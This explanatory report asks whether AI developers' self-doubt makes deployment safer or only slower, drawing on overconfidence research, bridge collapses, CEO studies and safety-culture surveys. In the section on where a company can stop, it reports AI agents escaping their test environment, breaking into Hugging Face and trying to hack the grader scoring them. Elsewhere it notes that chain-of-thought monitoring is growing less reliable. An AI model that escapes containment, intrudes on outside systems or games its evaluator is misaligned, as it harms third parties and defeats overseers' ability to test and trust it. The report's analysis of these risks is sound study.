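# Does developers' self-doubt make AI deployment safer, or only slower?

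## What does it mean for a developer to doubt itself, and what would count as safer?

A developer doubts itself when it believes it may be wrong that its AI system is safe, that its tests are sound, or that it should be building the system at all. In this report, "developers" means the few companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Senior people at two of these companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), say openly that the technology could do enormous damage, and continue to build it. Observers disagree about how valuable such doubt is.

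One view is that self-doubt makes developers less dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered it as reassurance in March 2023, when the company was releasing its model GPT-4. He told ABC News that people "should be happy that we are a little bit scared of this" (Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*, 2023). The reasoning is presumably that a developer who fears a fault is more likely than a confident one to look for it, test for longer and stop sooner when something seems off.

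The opposing view is that doubt slows development without making AI safer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but still holds that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He argues that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so extra months would have taught researchers little about the dangers. He likens studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

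Either view could be right about a particular delay, and a good deal depends on where in a model's life the delay falls.

### Where a company can stop

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. A company can delay this run or make it smaller. Before the run, there is no new model to leak or misbehave, but there is also none to test, so the company has to base its decision on forecasts, which can be wrong. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

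The next stage is internal deployment, in which staff use the model for the company's own tasks before it is released to the public, or without it ever being released. Outsiders see no change, but the model can still cause harm. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance, so the incident happened during testing and did not require a product launch.

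Internal use matters for speed as well, because companies now use their models to build the next ones. Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that if companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two months later. The estimate appears in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project to an essay in which Anthropic announced a six-week training delay. It is rough, because it is the median of a wide range of outcomes from a model of unprecedented events, but it concerns a rule that would not directly affect any public release.

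Then a company may give some outsiders limited access. In 2023, OpenAI first offered GPT-4's ability to read images to only a small set of users, including a group of visually impaired testers, according to Good Morning America. General release opens the model to the public or to all paying customers. The company still runs the model on its own computers, so it can add filters, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back an answer that somebody has already used.

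Publishing the weights is different because a developer that later changes its mind cannot recall the copies. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and in practice they are the model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights has much the same result, even though the company never decided to release them.

For this reason, a developer that acts on its doubt only at release may be acting late. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover argues against schemes that only block dangerous deployments. Poor security can let outsiders steal a company's research findings even if the company never deploys, or even builds, a dangerous model. Waiting until danger is close also means relying on being able to stop as fast as expected, like a driver who plans to brake near the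 edge of a cliff. Readers can accept this point about timing without believing that AI development is heading for disaster.

### What the doubt is about, and how far it goes

The simplest kind of self-doubt is doubt about the system. As models surpass people on more kinds of tasks, Pachocki writes, it is becoming "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" they are. A developer can also doubt its own tests and judgement. OpenAI's main method for checking how its models behave in new situations has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company's evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. This second doubt is more troubling, because passing a weak test is little evidence of safety and repeating the test adds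 little more.

Developers can also doubt whether they should build AI at all, a question that more testing can't settle, though it can settle doubts about a particular system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so a careful company can lower it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, reached the opposite answer in September 2026 and left, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing and that neither was acting responsibly.

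Each of these doubts can remain just a feeling. In mid-2023 Pachocki and a colleague saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up reasoning models. They spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", and wondering how to alert people. That was felt doubt, though perhaps nearer to dread, and OpenAI went on to build the models and sell them. Doubt is voiced when someone states it to colleagues or in public, whether or not any decision changes. Pachocki voiced his three years after those results, when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model's behaviour to follow what its developers and users intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yet the same essay explains that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself,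 because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

A company acts on doubt when the doubt changes what it trains, tests, restricts, delays or withholds. OpenAI's pause of parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported, counts. Coxon's resignation is harder to classify. It was a sacrifice and no doubt sincere, but a resignation changes who builds the model, and unless it also changes what the company does with the model, it is a strong form of voiced doubt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and defended the company's efforts.

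### Overconfidence and calibration

The idea that developers who doubt themselves are safer assumes that overconfidence causes failures. Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* with examples from a quiz. A student who thinks she got five answers right out of ten, when she got three, has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ranges, such as a lower and an upper figure for the length of the Nile that they are 90% sure the true length lies between. Nine in ten such ranges should contain the right answer, but in the studies that Moore and Healy cite, fewer than half did.

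All three can occur at an AI company. It may think its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests when they stop 90%. It may believe it is the most careful firm in the field when it is about average. Or it may forecast the next model's abilities with error bars so narrow that the results keep falling outside them.

These errors do not travel together, which matters for anyone trying to judge a developer by how humble it sounds. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own score and yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without any appeal to vanity. Somebody who has just finished a quiz has a rough impression of her score, and sensibly blends it with what she expected beforehand:

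estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. She knows even less about how other people did, so w is larger for them. Suppose she expected a score of 5, and w is 0.3 for herself and 0.6 for others. If the quiz is hard, everyone scores 2, and her impression is accurate, she will guess 2.9 for herself and 3.8 for the others. She overrates her own score but ranks herself below the rest. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 8, she will guess 7.1 for herself and 6.2 for the others, so she underrates her own score but ranks herself above the rest.

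On hard quizzes, people tend to overrate their own performance while believing that others did better. Making a frontier model safe is surely a hard task too. The pattern may not carry over from quizzes to companies, but if it does, a developer could honestly say that its rivals are probably better at safety and still overrate its own efforts.

Feeling unsure does not correct overprecision either. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments about everyday quantities such as commuting times, house values and temperatures. Such questions involve two kinds of uncertainty, because commutes differ from person to person and the respondent has only a hazy idea of how they differ. People allowed roughly the right amount for the variation in the world, but they did not spread their probabilities further to cover their own ignorance. They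 were aware of that ignorance but did not know how to put it into numbers. A team of developers may therefore be sincerely worried and still give its managers a forecast that is far too narrow.

Developers need calibration, the match between their stated confidence and how often they are right, which is easy to confuse with low confidence. Suppose a company makes 100 releases and two of them cause serious incidents. A team that called each release 98% safe was confident and well calibrated. A team that called each one 50% safe was full of doubt and badly wrong, and if the company had acted on its advice, it would have held back dozens of harmless products. But the first team could not have identified the two releases worth stopping, because it gave every release the same estimate. To help identify dangerous releases, a team's doubt has to increase with the danger of each one.

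People also probably don't divide neatly into confident and cautious types. Li (2024) compared overconfidence on baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable from one task to another. Overprecision might be, depending on how the researcher asks. *Overconfidence*, a chapter on behavioural economics, also points out a problem of hindsight. Stories that blame a person's failure on overconfidence rarely include a measurement of that person's confidence from before the failure, and they often mix up the forms of overconfidence. For example, the fact that most motorists think they drive better than average is not evidence about why a corporate merger failed.

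### Safer, or merely slower

A delay makes a release safer, rather than just later, if it lowers the probability or severity of harm compared with releasing on the original date.

Say a model has a 4% chance of causing an incident that would cost $1 billion, an expected loss of $40 million. The company waits eight weeks, and in that time testers find a fault and engineers repair it. The chance falls to 1% and the expected loss to $10 million, so the release is safer. It would also be safer if the chance stayed at 4% but the company limited access so that an incident could do only half the damage. If the eight weeks pass with no new tests, repairs or restrictions, and nobody outside the company uses the time to prepare, the chance is still 4% and the release is as dangerous as before. Any harm would come eight weeks later, which is still worth something to the people affected.

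We can't observe the same launch on two dates, so evidence that a delay made it safer has to come from what changed during the delay. Amodei asks anyone proposing a pause, "what would you do with the extra time?" A developer can use it to repair something or to find out whether anything needs repair. Finding out first can improve the decision, and decision theorists call that gain the value of information. Other people may also use the time, such as network operators who fix their systems before a model that can attack them goes on sale.

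Waiting can also raise the risk. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them, and that defenders now have only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. In his 2023 interview, Altman made a related argument: if a company built in secret for years and then released everything at once, the public would have no time to adjust, and the company would have learned nothing from users while the stakes were low. Both men's companies gain from releasing models, which is a reason to check their arguments against cases, not to dismiss them.

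Even a delay that makes a release safer may do more harm than it prevents. In the example above, waiting removed $30 million of expected loss, but if customers went without $50 million worth of benefits in the meantime, the delay did $20 million of net harm. Some of the benefits delayed could save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzes losses of this kind. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. This result depends heavily on counting only people alive now, who will die of something in any case. The case for hurrying weakens if we also give weight to generations not yet born,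 who would lose everything in a catastrophe and much less from a late start.

Even people who want a halt concede that it has drawbacks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that their own proposal would mean forgoing useful capabilities, losing the American lead, and causing losses to industry and financial markets. They also grant that it would open some paths to authoritarian power, though they think that risk is smaller than on the present course. A pseudonymous essayist, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, adds that a pause could become effectively permanent, because AI progress depends on investment and frightened investors may not return. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doubts this,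 because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace also considers the stakes of stopping too much minuscule compared with those of stopping too little.

They are arguing mostly about how long to wait, and when to wait is a separate dispute. Under many settings of Bostrom's models, the best course is to move quickly to high capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, when developers have a real system to study. In Westover's analogy, a driver who did this would be testing the brakes at the edge of the cliff.

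## Do overconfident engineers and executives cause more accidents?

Engineering history has many examples of confident people whose structures fell down, but these examples don't show that confidence was to blame. To show that, researchers would have to measure how sure builders were before an accident and compare them with equally sure builders whose work stood. They have done parts of this. They have found that engineers gave estimated ranges that were far too narrow, and they have compared companies' accident records with signs of confidence in their chief executives, with contradictory results.

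### Bridges that fell thirty years apart

In 1977 Paul Sibly, who wrote his doctoral thesis on predicting structural failures, and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, published *Structural accidents and their causes*. According to Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates failures, they examined 143 accidents and identified a series of bridge collapses in which a well-established type of design had suddenly failed.

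| Year | Bridge | Type | Cause of the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | The beams buckled sideways, and ties meant as a reserve of strength added to the load on them |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Wind, for which the design did not allow enough |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Parts under compression buckled during construction |
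| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | The deck began to oscillate in the wind |
| About 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Plates buckled because of small errors of shape and stresses left by welding |

Sibly and Walker attribute the failures to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not to these engineers providing less strength than the accepted method required. In the early, smaller bridges of each type, some effect had been too weak to matter, and designers paid it little attention. As the bridges grew, that effect came to determine whether they stood.

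The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest example. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had destroyed earlier suspension bridges, and he stiffened his own with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers had mostly stopped thinking about the danger, and they gradually left out the stiffening to make bridges slimmer. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. Other slender bridges had already begun to move in the wind before Tacoma Narrows collapsed in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

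In his chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, describes a cycle in which success makes designers careless. They grow bolder after a run of successes, until an enormous structure collapses. Engineers then become cautious, work from fundamentals and produce new designs that do well, until the caution wears off. Petroski cites Sibly's finding that each collapse came at a time of longer spans, slimmer shapes, more confidence in analysis or smaller safety factors (a safety factor is how many times stronger a structure is than its expected load requires).

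The gaps between the collapses are 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years, roughly a working generation. Sibly and Walker wondered whether each generation of engineers fails to teach the next the reasons for its rules, but they offered the interval only as "a point for discussion". In the early 1990s, Petroski used it to suggest that another dramatic failure might come around 2000. He thought the most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to a tower, because spans were growing quickly and the cables had started to shake in ways that designers had not foreseen.

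By 2004, four years after the forecast date, no completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered such a failure, as Petroski acknowledged in American Scientist. He pointed instead to two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so badly that they had to close within days of opening, in 1999 and 2000. Their designers had overlooked the sideways force of people's footsteps. That oversight fits Sibly and Walker's account of the cause very well, but the footbridges are much weaker support for the forecast, because Petroski had expected a dramatic failure, probably in one type of bridge, and then counted swaying in two bridges of another type. He wrote that the next test would come around 2030.

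There are other reasons to distrust the pattern. Sibly and Walker chose five episodes from 143 accidents, so the regular spacing could easily be luck. A bridge also needs to meet only one of Sibly's warning conditions, and many ambitious bridges that are still standing must have done so. Finally, nobody recorded how sure the designers were before each collapse.

Some of the disasters also had more ordinary causes. Engineers had already built spans as long as the Tay Bridge's, and the president of the court of inquiry thought the bridge was badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. At Quebec, where 75 workers died, the engineer in charge never visited the site.

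Some accidents happened even though people had doubts beforehand. The inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked that kind of construction, but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be doing well. Engineers also had doubts about launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the launch went ahead.

With cable-stayed bridges, doubt did lead to changes. When the cables of the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China began swinging by as much as four feet, engineers fitted a damper to one of them. That cable stayed still while its neighbours swayed, so they put dampers on the hundreds of others. Repairs like this may partly explain why the forecast failed. Petroski's American Scientist article is more pessimistic, arguing that such repairs had made engineers confident that they could control any problem in a new bridge, when nobody yet fully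 understood the aerodynamics.

### Asking engineers for a range

A better way to test whether engineers are overconfident is to ask them for a forecast and compare it with what happens. In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with a highway embankment north of Boston, adding earth until it gave way. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results two years later, and Christian (2007) retells them in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*.

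Seven recognized experts predicted how many feet of extra fill would make an embankment fail. Each gave a best estimate and a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. If the experts had been well calibrated, three or four of the ranges would have contained it. The embankment failed at 18.7 feet, which was outside all seven ranges.

The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian considers good because what matters is the total height of the embankment, and the extra fill was only the last part of it. But the experts had little idea how far off their individual estimates might be. Each had also given a minimum and a maximum, and only three of those ranges contained the true figure. Many of the ranges were about as wide as the same expert's 50% range, or narrower, which makes no sense if "minimum" and "maximum" have their usual meanings. Hynes and Vanmarcke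 concluded that engineers use these words so differently that they are almost meaningless without a probability attached.

Twenty-six people in the audience also made estimates, with much less time to think, and 16 of their 50% ranges (62%) contained the answer. Christian says it is not clear why they did better. They may have known that they knew less and allowed for it.

If all seven experts had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, all seven ranges would have missed in only about one in 128 such experiments. But the errors were surely related, since everyone was predicting the same embankment, and if it was unusually strong, they would all have been wrong together. We can't judge engineers in general from one embankment. Christian reports, though, that research on expert judgement usually finds the same pattern of good central estimates with ranges that are too narrow, and Moore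 and Healy also describe this pattern in people answering quiz questions.

This is good evidence that the experts were overconfident, but not that overconfidence causes accidents. On average they expected the embankment to fail about three feet sooner than it did, so a builder who trusted their average would have stopped in time. A forecast can be far too precise and still err on the safe side. Overconfidence becomes dangerous when a narrow range is wrong in the other direction and somebody relies on it to cut a safety margin or skip a check.

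Clean test results can mislead people in much the same way, and Christian works through an example. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a site hides a layer of soil that could turn liquid in an earthquake. If the layer is there, each borehole has a 30% chance of finding it. If it isn't, each borehole has a 5% chance of a false alarm. When the first borehole finds nothing, the chance that the layer exists falls only to 42%:

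(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.42

After three empty boreholes, the chance of a problem at the site is still about 29%, so an engineer who felt sure of the site would be overconfident. The inspector of the Dee bridge made a similar mistake if he took each standing bridge as strong evidence that the next would stand.

Engineers who work with soil and rock use what they call the observational method to act on doubts they can't remove. Before building, they list what could go wrong and plan a response to each problem. They take measurements during construction and change the design if the ground doesn't behave as expected. The method doesn't require anyone to feel humble. But the engineer needs access to whoever can order a change partway through the job, as Christian points out, and somebody has to pay for the measurements.

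### Two answers about chief executives

Engineers may judge whether a structure is strong enough, but executives set its budget and deadline. *The relationship between overconfidence and the introduction of risky products* (Simon and Houghton, 2003) studied product launches at high-technology firms and used survey answers to assess managers' confidence. Overconfident managers tended to launch products that were more pioneering. Managers who launched such products were more likely to say they were extremely certain of success, but the products were less likely to succeed.

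The study is about product success, so a failure need not have hurt anybody. Pioneering products are also risky no matter who launches them. The study gives a reason to discount a manager's certainty about something new, but it doesn't show whether a less certain manager would have done better with the same product.

Two other studies examine workplace harm directly, and their findings conflict. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, find higher injury rates at firms with overconfident chief executives. They attribute this to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture, which is plausible if staff learn from executives how much safety matters. The difference in injury rates is larger where headquarters makes more of the decisions and where staff turnover is higher. It is smaller where unions are stronger or corporate governance is more effective.

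Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, find fewer workplace accidents at firms with overconfident CEOs. They think this is because overconfident CEOs overestimate what new projects will earn, and so spend more on equipment and research than realistic ones would. Newer machines tend to be safer, so this spending protects workers even though that wasn't its purpose.

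Banerjee and colleagues measure confidence mainly through stock options, which give an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, so a prudent one would cash in options as soon as the rules allow. One who keeps them presumably expects the share price to go on rising. If an executive can buy shares at $30 that now trade at $100, each option would bring in $70, or 70% of the share price. The researchers class executives as overconfident if this figure reaches 67% at least twice, and keep that classification for the rest of the period.

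In American company data running to 2015, the firms of these executives had around 2.4% fewer accidents, and 1.3% fewer per employee. The difference is small. Because most firms have no accidents in a given year, the researchers added one to each firm's count, and the 2.4% applies to that sum. For a firm with the sample's average of 0.29 accidents a year, that is very roughly 0.03 fewer a year, or one fewer every thirty-odd years.

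The results fit the investment explanation. The benefit was larger in accident-prone industries, at 4.4%, and appeared in firms that were short of cash and in states with weak labor laws, where other executives might be tempted to skimp. It faded after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened oversight of companies. According to earlier research, the act made overconfident executives spend less. When a firm replaced an executive who was not overconfident with one who was, accidents fell by about 6%.

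Other details make the study harder to trust. In the introduction, overconfident executives reduce accidents by 14 percentage points at firms short of internal funds, but the figure in the results is 2.9% for firms short of cash. Banerjee and colleagues also suggest in one place that research-heavy firms have fewer accidents because they own less plant and machinery, while elsewhere they treat research spending as a way for confident executives to make the workplace safer. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent benefit may come from the kind of firm that overconfident executives run.

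An executive who holds on to options is also betting on the share price, which is different from judging the risk of an accident. Banerjee and colleagues tried another measure, the number of newspaper articles that call an executive confident or optimistic minus the number that use words such as cautious, and got much the same result. The public judges the heads of AI companies in quite a similar way, and in this study, executives who came across as cautious did not run safer firms.

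Both studies could still be right, because Chen and colleagues look at injury rates among workers, whereas Banerjee and colleagues look at a firm's industrial accidents. An executive who buys new machines and then sets punishing targets might have fewer breakdowns and more strained backs. In both studies, unions and stronger oversight weaken the link with confidence, reducing the harm in one and the benefit in the other. So an executive's temperament may matter most where few others can constrain their actions.

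### Worried leaders and well-paid ones

An executive who isn't overconfident may be calm and realistic, so these studies provide little evidence about people who actively worry. Part of *The Role of Personality in Product Recalls* (Gass, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, offers more direct evidence from 1,573 recalls at healthcare firms under 110 chief executives. Firms recalled products sooner after learning of a defect when their chief executives were more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions.

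Worried executives recalled faulty products sooner. Gass argues that they are more vigilant when uncertain and want to avoid the disapproval that comes with recalling late. The link between worry and faster recalls was stronger for executives who were also agreeable and for those who had recently had bad press. The finding supports the value of worry, because a faster recall reduces harm by limiting how many people are exposed to the faulty product. It also suggests that doubt doesn't always slow decisions.

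The study covers only defects that ended in a recall, so it doesn't show which executives left a defect alone. The executives' worry may also have been largely about blame. Fear of blame helps patients when a late recall would bring bad publicity, but it might not help when a firm can keep a fault quiet.

In another part of the thesis, Gass and his co-authors examined whether executives at 136 healthcare firms cared more about making gains or avoiding losses. They predicted that firms whose executives focused on gains would have more innovations and more product safety problems, and that firms whose executives focused on avoiding losses would have fewer of both. The data strongly supported three of the four predictions and partly supported the other.

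Caution makes products safer only if it lowers the share that are faulty. A cautious firm may have fewer safety problems just because it launches fewer products. Suppose one firm launches ten devices and two are faulty, while a more cautious firm launches five and one is faulty. The cautious firm has half as many problems but the same failure rate, and it provides patients with four fewer working devices.

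Pay, rather than overconfidence, could explain these findings. *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (Adam Wowak, 2015) describes a study by Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives of companies that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Between 2004 and 2011, chief executives who received more of their pay in stock options over two years were more likely to have product recalls the following year.

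Stock options reward gains without punishing losses. An executive with the right to buy shares at $50 makes $30 on each if the price rises to $80, and gets nothing whether it falls to $49 or to $20. The researchers reasoned that people paid this way would favor aggressiveness over thoroughness, leading to mistakes in design, production and distribution. This could happen without overconfidence, because an executive could judge the danger accurately, worry about it, and still find that hurrying pays.

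This complicates using options as a sign of confidence, because executives can keep only the options they were given. Banerjee and colleagues reply that their measure depends on the decision not to cash in, and that measures based on newspapers or on keeping shares give similar results. Wowak's finding also helps their case because it points the other way. If their measure only reflected generous option pay, one might expect it to go with more problems, though recalls and industrial accidents are different kinds of problems.

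Wowak and his colleagues found that stock options mattered less for executives who had been in the job a long time, and hardly at all for founders. They suggest that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. This is mildly encouraging, because founders still run some of the leading AI companies, but those founders may want above all to protect their companies from competitors.

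### Who chooses to build something new

All the comparisons so far share the difficulty that people are not assigned to risky projects at random. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, followed 627 chief executives at 290 large American firms from 1980 to 1994, and also judged confidence by whether executives held on to their stock options. When an overconfident executive arrived, the firm's patents, weighted by citations from other patents, rose by 25% to 35%. Banerjee and colleagues report that Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, also link overconfidence with more research spending and innovation.

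Galasso and Simcoe use a model of an executive's career to explain the link. Nobody, including the executive, knows whether she is talented, and the market's estimate of the chance is one half. If she innovates and succeeds, she looks more talented and her pay goes up. If she fails, she has to take a worse job in another industry.

Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Say a firm would pay $10 million for certain talent and nothing for someone certain to lack it, so an untested executive earns $5 million. Innovation succeeds 60% of the time for the talented and 30% for the rest. After a success the market thinks she is talented with a probability of two-thirds and pays her about $6.7 million. After a failure she can get $4 million elsewhere. If she agrees with the market about herself, she expects to succeed 45% of the time:

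0.45 × 6.67 + 0.55 × 4 = 5.2

An executive who is not overconfident can expect $5.2 million if she innovates and $5 million if she doesn't, so she will innovate only if the effort costs her less than $0.2 million. An overconfident executive who is 75% sure of her own talent puts her chance of success at 52.5% and her expected pay from innovating at $5.4 million, so she will innovate as long as the effort costs her less than $0.4 million.

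In the model, competition strengthens this effect, because success against strong rivals is better evidence of talent. The link between overconfidence and patents was also larger in the data for more competitive industries. If the same is true of AI, where a few companies compete fiercely, the people leading those companies, including those who talk about their fears, are probably more confident than most executives.

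The link was also stronger in firms with greater cash flows, which fits poorly with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that overconfident executives reduced accidents only where cash was short. If investment protects workers, and confident executives innovate more when they have plenty of money, some of the benefit should appear in cash-rich firms too. A firm can patent more without buying new machines, so both findings can be true, but together they make the investment explanation somewhat less convincing.

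Galasso and Simcoe suggest that shareholders may welcome overconfident executives because shareholders can bear the risk of a failed project more easily than the person running it. That reasoning is fair when the loss is money, but someone crossing a badly designed bridge can't bear the risk so easily and doesn't share in the profits.

This sorting of people into projects can distort accident figures in either direction. If confident people choose dangerous new technologies, their firms will have more accidents even if confidence never makes anyone careless, whereas firms in research-heavy businesses will look safe simply because they have little machinery. Researchers can compare firms within the same industry and year, as Banerjee and colleagues did, but that works poorly for a technology that only a few companies are building.

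Who joins and who stays also affects how much we can learn from a doubtful AI developer. Those who doubt the whole enterprise most strongly either never join or leave, as Coxon left Anthropic. A chief executive who stays and says the technology frightens him may well mean it, but he has already decided that the fear is not a good enough reason to stop.

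## Do safety culture surveys show that worried organisations have fewer accidents?

Safety culture surveys give only indirect evidence that worried organisations have fewer accidents. They mostly measure whether workers think their managers put safety first, and workplaces where workers think so tend to have fewer injuries. Few surveys measure whether anyone is worried, and workers who are anxious by temperament have slightly more accidents than others.

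### Worry as a habit

The idea that worry protects an organisation comes largely from studies of places that ran dangerous technology and had few accidents. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent time on aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear power plant, and called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study management, later described five habits of such organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the first of which is "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and they grow more suspicious after a long run of success, whereas Petroski's bridge designers grew less so.

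In one well-known example, a seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Commanders sent the planes in the air to land bases until the crew found it, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the seaman. Whether the commanders were anxious or calm, what mattered was that a sailor could admit a mistake and that officers acted on the doubt it raised by stopping flights.

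The theory shares a weakness with the bridge stories. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and then studied their habits, but other organisations may have had the same habits and worse luck.

Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe tested the theory in *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007) by asking nurses in 125 hospital units nine questions about habits such as discussing mistakes and what to learn from them. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. A unit can lower its count by not reporting errors, but nurses who discuss mistakes openly probably report more of them, so the real difference may be larger than the recorded one. This is decent evidence that the habits help, though again the questions were about what nurses did, not how uneasy they felt.

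Psychologists Laura Fruhen and Rhona Flin study "chronic unease", which is closer to worry itself. It is a manager's lasting discomfort about whether risks are under control. They and a colleague used earlier research and interviews with senior managers to break it down into pessimism, a tendency to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking and the ability to imagine how things could go wrong. Interviews can't establish that uneasy managers have fewer accidents, though they are a good way to learn how managers think about unease. A manager who has never had a serious accident may credit vigilance when the cause was luck. And if vigilance and imagination do help, a manager might have both without worrying much.

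### Asking people at 63 nuclear sites

Safety climate means workers' perceptions of how much safety matters at their workplace. Safety culture is the wider set of shared habits and priorities, but many people use the terms interchangeably. To measure climate, researchers ask workers how far they agree with a list of statements and average each person's answers. If colleagues answer similarly enough, the researchers average their scores for the team or site and compare the result with the accident record.

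Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed workers at 63 nuclear power sites, 97% of those in the United States. Two of the researchers worked for the plants' regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the third worked for the industry's own safety institute. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, and 48% replied. Workers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers kept 60 of these, covering nine topics, for analysis.

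Nuclear accidents are too rare to study this way, so the researchers used signs of trouble such as unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no link. A negative correlation here means that sites with better survey answers tended to have fewer shutdowns.

| Topic | What one of the statements says | Correlation with shutdowns in 2010 | In 2011 |
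|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | The station routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | I am not afraid to tell my supervisor about my mistakes | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Questioning attitude | Staff promptly report conditions that can affect nuclear safety | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Priority of safety | Nuclear safety comes before production goals | −0.23 | −0.21 |
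| Training quality | Training gives me the knowledge my job requires | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| All 60 statements | | −0.37 | −0.27 |

With only 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about −0.25 could easily be due to chance. The survey answers can account for about 14% of the differences between sites in the same year and 7% in the next (the square of each correlation). That is modest but useful, especially because an earlier NRC review had found such evidence easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. The overall score was also linked with several other measures, such as chemical impurities in a plant's systems, but had no clear link with staff injuries in either year.

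The "questioning attitude" topic is the closest to preoccupation with failure. Sites that scored well on it had fewer staff injuries in 2011 (−0.33) and fewer safety complaints to the NRC in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). Fewer complaints could mean that the plant had fewer problems, that staff trusted managers to deal with them, or that staff were afraid to complain. Fear seems less likely where staff say that people report problems promptly.

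### Do good answers prevent injuries, or follow from them?

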